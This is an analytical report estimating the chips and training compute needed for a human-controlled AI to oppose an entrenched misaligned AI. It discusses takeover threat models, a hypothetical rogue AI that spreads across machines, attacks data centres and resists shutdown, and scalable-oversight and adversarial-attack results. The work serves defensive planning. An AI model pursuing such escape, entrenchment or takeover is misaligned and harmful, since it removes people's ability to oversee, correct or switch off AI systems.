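# How Much Compute It Would Take to Train an AI That Could Contest a More Capable Incumbent

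## The question and the units it is measured in

Developers train large AI models by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, usually in purpose-built data centres. How many chips a developer needs depends mostly on how capable the model has to be, how good its training methods are and how long it can wait. Analysts have worked out this number for many commercial models. This report is about how many chips it would take to train an AI system to oppose a more capable one that people no longer control, a project nobody has yet had to attempt.

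In this scenario, a misaligned AI system (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) has become entrenched. People cannot simply switch off this incumbent, perhaps because copies of it run in too many places or because too much of the economy depends on it. Some group outside its control, such as a government or a company, decides that its best hope is a second system, the challenger, that works for people and is strong enough to obstruct the incumbent. The incumbent starts ahead and may well keep improving while the challenger is being trained.

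The number of chips needed determines which ways of getting them are worth considering. Three hundred chips fit into about forty standard servers, which a university might already own. Thirty thousand need a data centre that draws as much electricity as about 30,000 American homes, and the supplier will notice an order that large. At several hundred thousand, only a handful of companies and governments have the hardware, and an entrenched incumbent could easily be running on it already. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten would lead people to reject a feasible project if it is too high, or to bet on a hopeless one if it is too low.

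No published study appears to compute this number directly. Researchers have made scattered measurements of its parts, mostly for other purposes. An estimate has to combine these measurements, which works only if they all use the same units.

### Operations and chips

The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP per second, the speed of a chip, looks confusingly similar.) Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer spends on training a model. As Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, explains, it depends roughly on two things, the size of the model and the amount of data. The usual rule is

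training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those models only that fraction counts.

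The rule covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training, which turns the raw model into a useful assistant, now includes a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards successful attempts. The rule leaves out the FLOP used in post-training, so a training total should include them wherever the developer or an outside estimate gives a figure.

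To turn FLOP into hardware, analysts usually count in H100s, after the Nvidia chip that came to dominate AI training in 2023. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, the number format long standard in training. No real training run reaches that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, and 40% is a reasonable round figure for pretraining. The number of chips is then

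chips = training compute / (peak speed × utilisation × time)

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one H100 at 40% utilisation delivers 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing the training compute by that figure gives the second column below. The rent and electricity figures assume about $2 per chip-hour and about 1.26 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking. Both rates come from an estimate for the model Grok 4 by Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI hardware and models.

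| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | H100s for one year | Rent | Average power over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 80 | $1.4 million | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 800 | $14 million | 4 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 8,000 | $140 million | 40 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 | 40,000 | $690 million | 200 MW |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 80,000 | $1.4 billion | 400 MW |

These conversions can be off by a factor of two either way. For Grok 4, which took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the formula gives 160,000 H100s for 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours, which is about 114,000 H100s over the same period. That estimate and the FLOP total imply that each chip delivered about 56% of its 16-bit peak. An H100 also works twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so a team that trains in 8-bit could need perhaps half as many chips.

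Reinforcement learning, by contrast, increases the number of chips needed. The model has to write long attempts before they can be scored, which uses the chips inefficiently. One rough outside estimate puts utilisation at a third to a quarter of the pretraining level. If half of a model's FLOP went on reinforcement learning at that rate, the project would need two to two and a half times as many chips as the table shows.

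The same chips do four times as much work in a year as in 90 days, so extending the run to a year cuts each chip count to about a quarter and leaves the rent unchanged. The saving is smaller if the project has to finish by a fixed date, because a one-year run must start nine months earlier than a 90-day run, using the training methods available then. Epoch AI's analysis of training times assumes that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, the older methods need about 2.3 times as much compute, which reduces the fourfold saving in chips to a factor of about 1.8.

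The same trade-off sets a limit on how long a run is worth making. If efficiency grows by a factor of e^g each year, a run of T years that ends on a fixed date yields effective output proportional to T × e^(−gT), and that expression peaks at T = 1/g. With threefold yearly progress in software and 1.35-fold progress in what a dollar of hardware can do, g is about 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. This matches the median that Epoch AI reports, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. A challenger project might be stuck with whatever chips it could get, though, and then better hardware elsewhere is no reason to wait. Only software counts, g falls to about 1.1, and the best length rises to about 11 months. So a one-year run is a sensible option for such a project, provided that it has a year to spend. (The calculation also assumes that the team freezes its methods on the first day. A team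 that can work improvements in along the way loses less.)

### Compute and capability

The challenger needs to reach a certain level of capability, which FLOP measure poorly across time. Training methods improve, so a FLOP used with this year's methods produces more capability than one used with last year's. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained from better software, relative to a fixed starting point.

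In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that methods which became available afterwards are worth a factor of about 3. A run of 10^26 FLOP with the newer methods would then have the same effective compute as the original run and should give a model of about the same level. Over 90 days, it would need 32,000 H100s instead of 96,000. Both inputs are guesses, but any estimate for the challenger has to use the same arithmetic.

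Effective compute is still an input, and the most convenient measure of the output is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, but a combined scale can keep measuring progress past that point. Its zero is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154, with an uncertainty range of roughly 152 to 158, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence of a real difference. Epoch AI also finds that growth in the best score sped up by about 90% in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering.

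Developers have their own metric, pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve after OpenAI had published its own. Kaplan notes that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, which is a serious omission for a system that has to act in the world against an opponent. The ECI is a better fit, though a benchmark score also does not directly measure the ability to win a contest.

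### How large the largest runs are

Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), had the largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Less precise outside estimates for some 2026 models are higher. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six.

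Most of these numbers are estimates, because the large companies keep their training details secret. Where a developer has published the size of the model and its data, or the number of chips and the length of the run, the arithmetic above gives a fairly firm figure. The figures for Grok 4 rest on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls vague. For models with no such details, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute it knows. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. Its figure for Claude Opus 4, from 2025, is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which it labels speculative.

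Even less information is public about the models of 2026. Bhatia, in an article first published by The New York Times, gives an estimate of almost 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Other outside guesses for the year's largest models were above 10^27 FLOP, which at the conversion rate used here would require more than 320,000 H100s for 90 days.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them well below it, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, also reports his explanation that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute. His figure includes post-training, as backslashN points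 out.

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models began with a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit precision, about 50,000 H100s' worth, and in the thread he cut that to about 25,000 H100s' worth. He also observed that "most" leaves room for exceptions. The biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and his revised guess for Fable 5 is the 3 × 10^26 in the example above. For a still larger model that he expects in 2027, he lowered his estimate from 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit precision to 1.5 × 10^27 in 16-bit. Anthropic's statement does not refute the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which concerns a different company, but that is also an outside estimate of a closed model and probably deserves a wide margin of error.

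Anthropic's figure matters more to the challenger than the size of the record run, because it means that at least one developer trained models at or near the 2026 frontier with less compute than 32,000 H100s can provide in 90 days. Another team might need more, for two reasons. First, according to IT之家, Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and a project without its methods would need more compute for the same result. Second, a model's total can leave out the compute used to train a larger model that it learned from. Nesov suspects that one of the later Opus models learned partly from the outputs of a larger sibling, in which case the total should include the sibling's training.

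People who design international agreements on AI need the same estimate, because they want to know how many chips a covert developer would need. backslashN took the disclosure as bad news for proposals that rely on monitoring every large cluster, and another commenter in the thread concluded that secret projects would be easier than one such plan had assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. That seems right, and it applies equally to a challenger, which wants some of the same capabilities for a different purpose.

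### The fleets of the leading developers

Big developers have far more chips than they use for training runs. Their fleets matter here because they are the most obvious places to find chips, and because they give an idea of the hardware an incumbent might have if it arose inside one of these companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power, owned or rented, the five largest developers used at the end of 2025. The last column below adds what each fleet could deliver in 90 days at 40% utilisation if it did nothing else.

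| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 5.4 × 10^27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 4.9 × 10^27 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 3.7 × 10^27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.9 × 10^27 |

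An H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware with the computing power of one H100, so different kinds of chip can be added together. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares chips by their speed at 8-bit precision, where an H100 does about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, while the conversion used here takes the 16-bit speed. This makes little difference for the fleets of 2025, because most chips of that time, like the H100, were about twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, so the ratio between chips stays the same. It will matter for newer fleets. Nvidia's Rubin chips, by Nesov's account, are 4.4 times as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, so an 8-bit count gives more than twice as many H100-equivalents for them as a 16-bit count.

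The OpenAI figure has the best support. The company disclosed that its data centres drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave a similar figure of 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure relies on a leaked OpenAI memo, and the ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how the parent companies divide their chips.

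These numbers are a year old and have surely grown. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later, and then to 1.7 million. Epoch AI reports that the company committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. At unchanged prices, that would suggest about 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, though this estimate is extrapolated from spending, not based on a count of chips.

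A single training run looks small even against the older figures. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would have occupied less than 3% of Anthropic's fleet in December 2025, and a run the size of Grok 4's would have occupied about a quarter of SpaceXAI's. One building can hold enough chips for either. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site of the time could complete more than twenty runs of GPT-4's size each month, or over 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Much of the world's AI hardware is also outside the leading companies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all five developers together probably had under half.

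A challenger project would need compute for more than one final training run, but it might need less than today's frontier. The estimate therefore starts from the capability the challenger must reach and subtracts the compute that better software, open models and distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) can save. It then adds the compute needed to close the gap with an incumbent that keeps improving, run experiments, do alignment work and run copies of the finished system. The report then covers how low the requirement could fall and compares the total number of chips needed with the ways of obtaining them.

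## How capable the challenger must be

How much compute the challenger needs depends on what it has to do to the incumbent. To "contest" a more capable AI could mean

- matching it in general ability, so that the challenger can compete with it for money, hardware and influence in any field
- denying it some of its resources, for instance by removing its copies from computers it has taken over
- defending particular systems, such as a power grid or a military network, so that the incumbent cannot get in
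- beating it at one narrow task that happens to matter

A general match needs roughly the incumbent's own effective compute. A narrow win might need a tiny fraction of that, if the incumbent has a weakness that someone can find. The compute needed for denial and defence is harder to estimate, because both depend on how good the challenger must be at finding flaws in computer systems. A project that trains a general rival when a narrow tool would do could use hundreds of times more compute than it needs. If the goal does require a general rival, a project that trains only a narrow tool will probably lose.

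### The case for matching the incumbent

A strategy-stealing argument shows that in some games, such as Hex, the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. An extra move never hurts in these games, so both players would win, which is impossible.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), applied a looser version of the idea to AI. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could divide into 99 equal groups. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, by symmetry each should expect to end up with as much as the AI, and people as a whole keep 99%. This symmetry argument comes from earlier work by Jessica Taylor. The assumption is that people can copy whatever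 methods the AI uses to pursue its fixed long-term goal, and use them to gain influence that they can later put to any purpose.

The same argument is discouraging for a challenger, because the incumbent may hold the larger share of resources. A challenger that is as effective as the incumbent but controls a tenth of their combined resources should expect to get a tenth of the influence. To expect half, it needs half the resources as well as equal ability, and training compute provides only the ability.

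Christiano also lists ways in which the assumption could fail, and they mostly favour the unaligned side. Most obviously, if developers cannot make their most capable systems work for people, the unaligned AI has a kind of ability that people cannot copy. People are also fragile, so an AI that does not need food or air can threaten to kill them, and they cannot make an equivalent threat in return. Keeping control of a system can also make it less likely to succeed, because a system that acts only on plans its users understand and approve cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to follow. A challenger with handicaps like these would need to be better than the incumbent in other ways to match it.

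*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a reason to think that even a modest lead is dangerous. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world, and a soft takeoff is a gradual one, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argues from historical cases that one project could still get a decisive advantage in a soft takeoff. If a lead of about 30 years was enough at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, three years would be enough at ten times that pace, and less than four months at a hundred times. At the fastest pace, a single 90-day training run would take up most of the lead needed for a decisive advantage.

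This is weak evidence. Kokotajlo himself described the post as an argument by analogy and, at best, one argument among many. Within a few months he realised that one of its key arguments was "importantly flawed", and his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the flaw and offers an improved version. The argument also depends on the leader keeping its innovations to itself. If capable models and methods leak within months, as many have so far, a lead of a given length gives it less of an advantage.

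### What a weaker player can expect to win

Researchers have measured how much compute an AI needs to beat another AI at board games, and they found a surprisingly regular relationship between compute and winning. Nobody has measured this for a real conflict between AIs.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. The models learned with AlphaZero, a method in which a program improves by playing against itself. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, played them against each other 1,024 times per pair, and gave each one an Elo rating, the system that chess uses. A player who trails by D points wins with probability

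P = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Over the range where extra compute helped at all, ten times the training compute was worth about 500 points. That is enough to work out what share of a rival's compute gives a particular chance of winning. For a one-in-four chance, D is 400 × log10(3), or 191 points. This is 0.38 of a tenfold step, and 10^−0.38 is 0.42, so the weaker player needs about 42% of its rival's compute. For a one-in-ten chance, D is 382 points and the share is about 17%. In general,

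share of the rival's compute = (P / (1 − P))^0.8

The table below applies this to an incumbent trained with 10^27 FLOP, about as much as the higher outside guesses for 2026 models.

| Chance of winning | Share of incumbent's compute | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 × 10^26 | 55,000 |
| 25% | 42% | 4.2 × 10^26 | 130,000 |
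| 50% | 100% | 10^27 | 320,000 |
| 90% | 580% | 5.8 × 10^27 | 1.9 million |

All of Jones's models used the same training method, so the shares are really shares of effective compute, not of raw FLOP.

The weakest input is the assumption that ten times the compute is worth 500 points. Jones's largest models used about 10^17 FLOP, ten billion times less than the incumbent in the table. Neumann and Gros found similar scaling to Hex in the games Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), but there is no particular reason to expect the same slope in a contest over computer networks. The more compute matters to the outcome, the larger the share of the incumbent's compute the challenger needs. If ten times the compute were worth only 250 points, a one-in-four chance would take 17% of the incumbent's compute and a one-in-ten chance 3%. At 1,000 points,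 they would take 64% and 42%.

Jones also mentions a toy model that behaves much like Hex. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player's chance of winning is its share of the combined compute, so a one-in-four chance requires a third of the rival's compute and a one-in-ten chance requires a ninth. These fractions are a bit lower than the Hex figures.

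The straight-line relationship in Hex has limits at both ends. Below a certain amount of compute, the models played no better than chance. At the top, the best models played perfectly and more compute added nothing. This upper limit could help a challenger a lot, because the incumbent's extra ability gives it no advantage on a task that both sides can do about as well as possible. Harder problems take more compute to reach that limit, though. In Hex, the compute needed for perfect play went up sevenfold each time Jones added a row and a column to the board.

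A model can also make up for less training by using more compute during play. On the 9 × 9 board, Jones found that a model with a tenth of its rival's training compute could play as well if it used about fifteen times as much compute per move. This would help a project that still has its chips after training, unless the incumbent has more chips and also uses more compute per move.

Overseeing a stronger AI is closer to what a challenger would do than playing Hex is. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treated the supervision of a strong AI by a weaker one as a game with ratings, in four settings: the party game Mafia, debates, the detection of hidden backdoors in code, and a wargame. It then estimated how well a chain of overseers would do, in which each trusted system vets a somewhat stronger one. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight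 succeeded 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in debate, 10.0% with backdoors and 9.4% in the wargame. The plain Elo formula gives the weaker side a 9% chance of winning across a gap of that size, so three of the four results were not much better than the formula predicts. Debate was much more favourable, so the choice of task might matter as much to a challenger as a several-fold increase in compute.

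### Why a real conflict is not a symmetric game

In Jones's Hex tournament, both players started from an empty board, followed the same rules and took turns going first. None of these conditions would hold for a challenger. The incumbent starts with hardware, money and perhaps hidden access to other people's computers, and can use them to get more. It might attack the challenger's data centre before training finishes. If it has more chips, it can also run far more copies of itself than the challenger can, which a rating for a single player does not account for.

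The challenger has some advantages. People can give it legal access to buildings, power stations and networks, while an incumbent without human allies may have to break in. And if the challenger only wants to obstruct an incumbent that wants to control everything, it can pick its target from the many places the incumbent has to hold at once.

The number of attempts also matters. A challenger with a one-in-four chance of success per attempt has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts, provided that it survives its failures. But a challenger that must survive ten attacks, with a 90% chance each time, survives all ten only 35% of the time. So 42% of the incumbent's compute might be plenty for repeated sabotage but far too little for a long defence.

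Elo ratings also assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This assumption fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, where ratings can't predict who will win. If conflicts between AI systems are partly like this, a weak challenger could beat a strong incumbent if its particular strengths matched the incumbent's weaknesses.

### Beating a stronger system at one task

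The best evidence that a challenger can beat a more capable incumbent comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program solely to beat it. During training, this program played game after game against a frozen copy of KataGo.

The attacker used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. A general player with 14% of its rival's compute would win about 8% of games by the Hex formula. KataGo plays better when it searches more positions before each move, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. A simpler attack took 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo with its search turned off. Without search,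 KataGo is still about as good as a top-100 European player.

Amateurs easily beat the AIs that attack KataGo. The main attack works because KataGo misevaluates large groups of its own stones that form a ring, and lets its opponent capture them. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never played. Human experts learned to carry it out without a computer, so using the weakness took almost no compute in this case, although finding it took a lot.

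KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- The program that studied the attack never lost to the original attacker. Further training, using 8% as much compute as the defence, brought the attacker's win rate back up to 92%.
- Nine rounds of training an attacker and a defender in turn produced a program that beat all the earlier attackers. The last attacker still won 90% of games against it with 26% of its compute, and another won 81% with under 5%.
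- A Go program built on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, lost to the same class of attack.

Extra search gave the defender some protection. When the defender searched 65,536 positions per move, the attacker with 26% of the compute still won 42% of games, even though it cannot really play Go.

Much of this may not carry over to a challenger, because the attackers needed to play against the exact version they were trying to beat. The updated KataGo never lost to the old attacker, and Tseng and colleagues beat it only by training against the updated program. A challenger project might have an old copy of the incumbent, perhaps from the company that built it, but an incumbent that keeps changing could have fixed the weakness before anyone exploits it. Go also has fixed rules, a small set of legal moves and a clear winner, so a program can easily practise a huge number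 of times. A project can't rehearse taking a data centre back from a hostile AI in the same way.

If KataGo is typical, a challenger will also have weaknesses that take little compute to find. The incumbent may have more compute to search for them and a better chance of stealing a copy of the challenger to practise on.

The 0.13% figure should therefore not be used as an estimate of the compute needed to beat a stronger AI. It does show that general ability sets no firm lower limit on that compute. If a single narrow win would be enough, such as one that let people switch off an important cluster, the best use of the first few thousand chips might be to search a captured copy of the stronger AI for weaknesses.

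### Specialised systems for hunting a rogue AI

The published proposal closest to a challenger comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice about a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens human survival. His options are high-altitude nuclear explosions that would damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools, which are narrow models with little or no freedom to act on goals of their own.

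One of these tools is digital vermin, a concept Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist. These would be self-copying programs that spread to new machines, adapt to them and use up processing power that the rogue AI would otherwise have. He compares them to a pest that people deliberately introduce into an ecosystem that another species is taking over. The other tool, hunter/killer AI, would spread similarly but look for the rogue AI and remove it.

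A program that only has to occupy a machine would probably need a very different amount of training compute from one that has to hunt an opponent there. The first might be small, and once it spreads it runs on hardware that the project does not own. The hunter has to outwit an adaptable opponent on each machine, which is much closer to matching that opponent's general capability. Vermeer does not estimate compute for either, and he thinks most of the technical requirements for digital vermin are impossible to determine at this stage.

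He doubts both. A capable enough rogue AI might adapt faster than the vermin and wipe them out, or might already have secured its machines against them. The project would want a kill switch to remove the vermin after the crisis, but the rogue AI could find and use it.

The hunter must be strong enough to beat the rogue AI while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects these requirements could be incompatible. The hunter might need the rogue AI's independence to win, but that independence might make it a second rogue AI. The same tension threatens the strategy-stealing assumption, and extra training compute does not obviously resolve it.

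Vermeer sees one possible advantage for the hunter: people could give it whole data centres, while a rogue AI running on stolen computing power has to gather it from scattered devices and overcome their defences to keep it. He thinks this might make up for the constraints on the hunter, if capability depends on available compute. The advantage would be large against an AI that has escaped onto ordinary computers, but it would disappear against an incumbent entrenched in the data centres, where people could not simply turn the hardware off.

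Even so, Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the nuclear or internet options, but he thinks so poorly of those options that this is a weak endorsement.

### How suddenly the required ability can appear

Both kinds of tool would have to be very good at getting into computer systems and staying there. Vermeer assumes that this ability would be available, since the rogue AI would already have it. But a slightly weaker AI would not necessarily have most of that ability.

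The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results of a test on the hardest simulated company network that the institute had built. Unlike its earlier networks, this one had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details for the three OpenAI models in the test:

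| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only in July 2026. On this network, success went from never to always between one model and the next.

A jump like this can happen without a jump in the underlying ability. A long attack has many steps, and a model that fails at any one of them may fail altogether. If a task has 30 steps, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time completes the whole task about 4% of the time, while one that gets each right 99% of the time completes it 74% of the time. Real models can retry and recover from mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how steady progress on individual steps can produce a sudden rise in success on the whole task.

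Other tests of the same models showed a smaller rise. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the AI security company Irregular, found that the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "elite" category. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute also acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

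The conditions were easier than those of a real conflict. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. Automated controls were in place, but no security team was watching and responding. An incumbent would watch its own machines closely, so a challenger would probably need more ability to dislodge it than the models needed for this network.

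The main lesson for a compute estimate is to leave a margin. Under the Elo formula, a project with slightly less compute has slightly worse odds, but against a fixed obstacle, a project that falls slightly short might get nothing at all, and it may not know where the threshold is until it has trained the model. Once a model is past the threshold, using it is cheap. A successful run cost a few hundred dollars, while renting the compute for a 10^27 FLOP training run costs about $1.4 billion.

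The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the test network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Two models still got through it the first time it was used, so careful human work alone would probably not keep out an incumbent as capable as those models. A defender with an equally capable model could attack its own network first, at $168 a try, and fix the flaws it finds. It would also have the design documents and the right to disconnect parts of the network, which the incumbent lacks. A defender with a weaker model would miss some of the flaws that the incumbent can find, and the incumbent may need only one of them to get in.

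*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about designing practical safeguards for American critical infrastructure against a future superintelligence. If these safeguards worked, they would also protect against people who misuse an obedient AI. They seem most plausible for systems that, unlike a whole economy, are small enough to check completely and can run without a network connection. A defender of such a system might get close to the kind of ceiling that Jones saw in Hex.

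So unless the incumbent has a weakness that is easy to exploit, a serious attempt at denial or defence needs a model about as capable as the two that solved the network, and a general match needs at least that. The outside estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute is almost 10^27 FLOP. Judging by Anthropic's lower figure for most of its 2026 models, a tenth of that could be enough for a developer with very good methods, although the institute has not yet tried other companies' models on the network. A reasonable starting point is therefore 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, for an incumbent no stronger than the best public models of late 2026 and before any savings from later software or existing models.

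## How fast the compute for a given capability falls

The range of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP assumes 2026 training methods. A project that starts later should need less compute, and the reduction compounds each year. Suppose a model took 10^27 FLOP, or 320,000 H100s for 90 days. If the requirement falls threefold a year, matching that model two years later would take about 36,000 H100s for the same 90 days. If it falls tenfold a year, 3,200 would be enough. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about threefold to about 60-fold, so few other inputs affect the number of chips as much.

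### Catching up and pulling ahead

People use "software progress" for two quantities. Catch-up efficiency is how much less compute later models need to match a capability someone has already reached. Progress at the frontier is how much further the leading developers get with a given amount of compute because their methods have improved.

Catch-up is fairly easy to observe because it takes only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Measuring progress at the frontier requires estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to produce this year's best model. Nobody tests this directly at full scale, because matching the model with less efficient methods would take more money. Researchers usually train a series of smaller models with the old methods and extrapolate.

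Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is achievable, may find out how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. In a February 2026 review of the evidence, Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that distillation does not help the leader in the same way. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities, but it cannot produce a new level of capability from the same 10^25 FLOP.

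A challenger cares first about catch-up progress, because its minimum target is a level that public models had reached by late 2026. Progress at the frontier starts to matter if the challenger has to match an incumbent that is ahead of every other system. Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level, but it begins only after some model has reached that level. If an AI takes over within weeks of reaching a new level, nobody will have had time to reduce the compute needed to match it.

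### How researchers estimate the rate

The simplest method is to pick a benchmark score, find the first model that reached it, and look for later models that reached it with less compute. On a graph of compute against release date, these models form a falling line, and its slope gives the yearly reduction.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher used models released between March 2023 and September 2025, with compute figures mostly from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index averaged ten benchmarks at the time. For every fifth point on the index, he drew a line showing how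 the compute needed to reach that score changed over time. The median slope was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average using his own weights for each level was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

The rate varies widely between individual lines. At a score of 20 the requirement fell about 9-fold a year, at 30 about 17-fold, at 50 only 2-fold (from two models released weeks apart), and at 45 about 30,000-fold. The last figure is too steep to be a real trend. The first model to score 45 was xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. The two companies had different methods and budgets, and the graph shows that difference as a week of progress.

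Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable. He also suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B explained the high rates, since their developers had probably made up for mediocre methods with extra compute. Scher removed both models and got 44-fold for the weighted average and 16-fold for the median, and Shah withdrew that part of his criticism. Shah agreed that threefold a year was too low, but he still thought Scher's numbers were too high as a measure of real catch-up. Later models have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and some of the questions may have leaked into their data. Many also reason at length before answering, which saves training compute partly by using more when the model runs.

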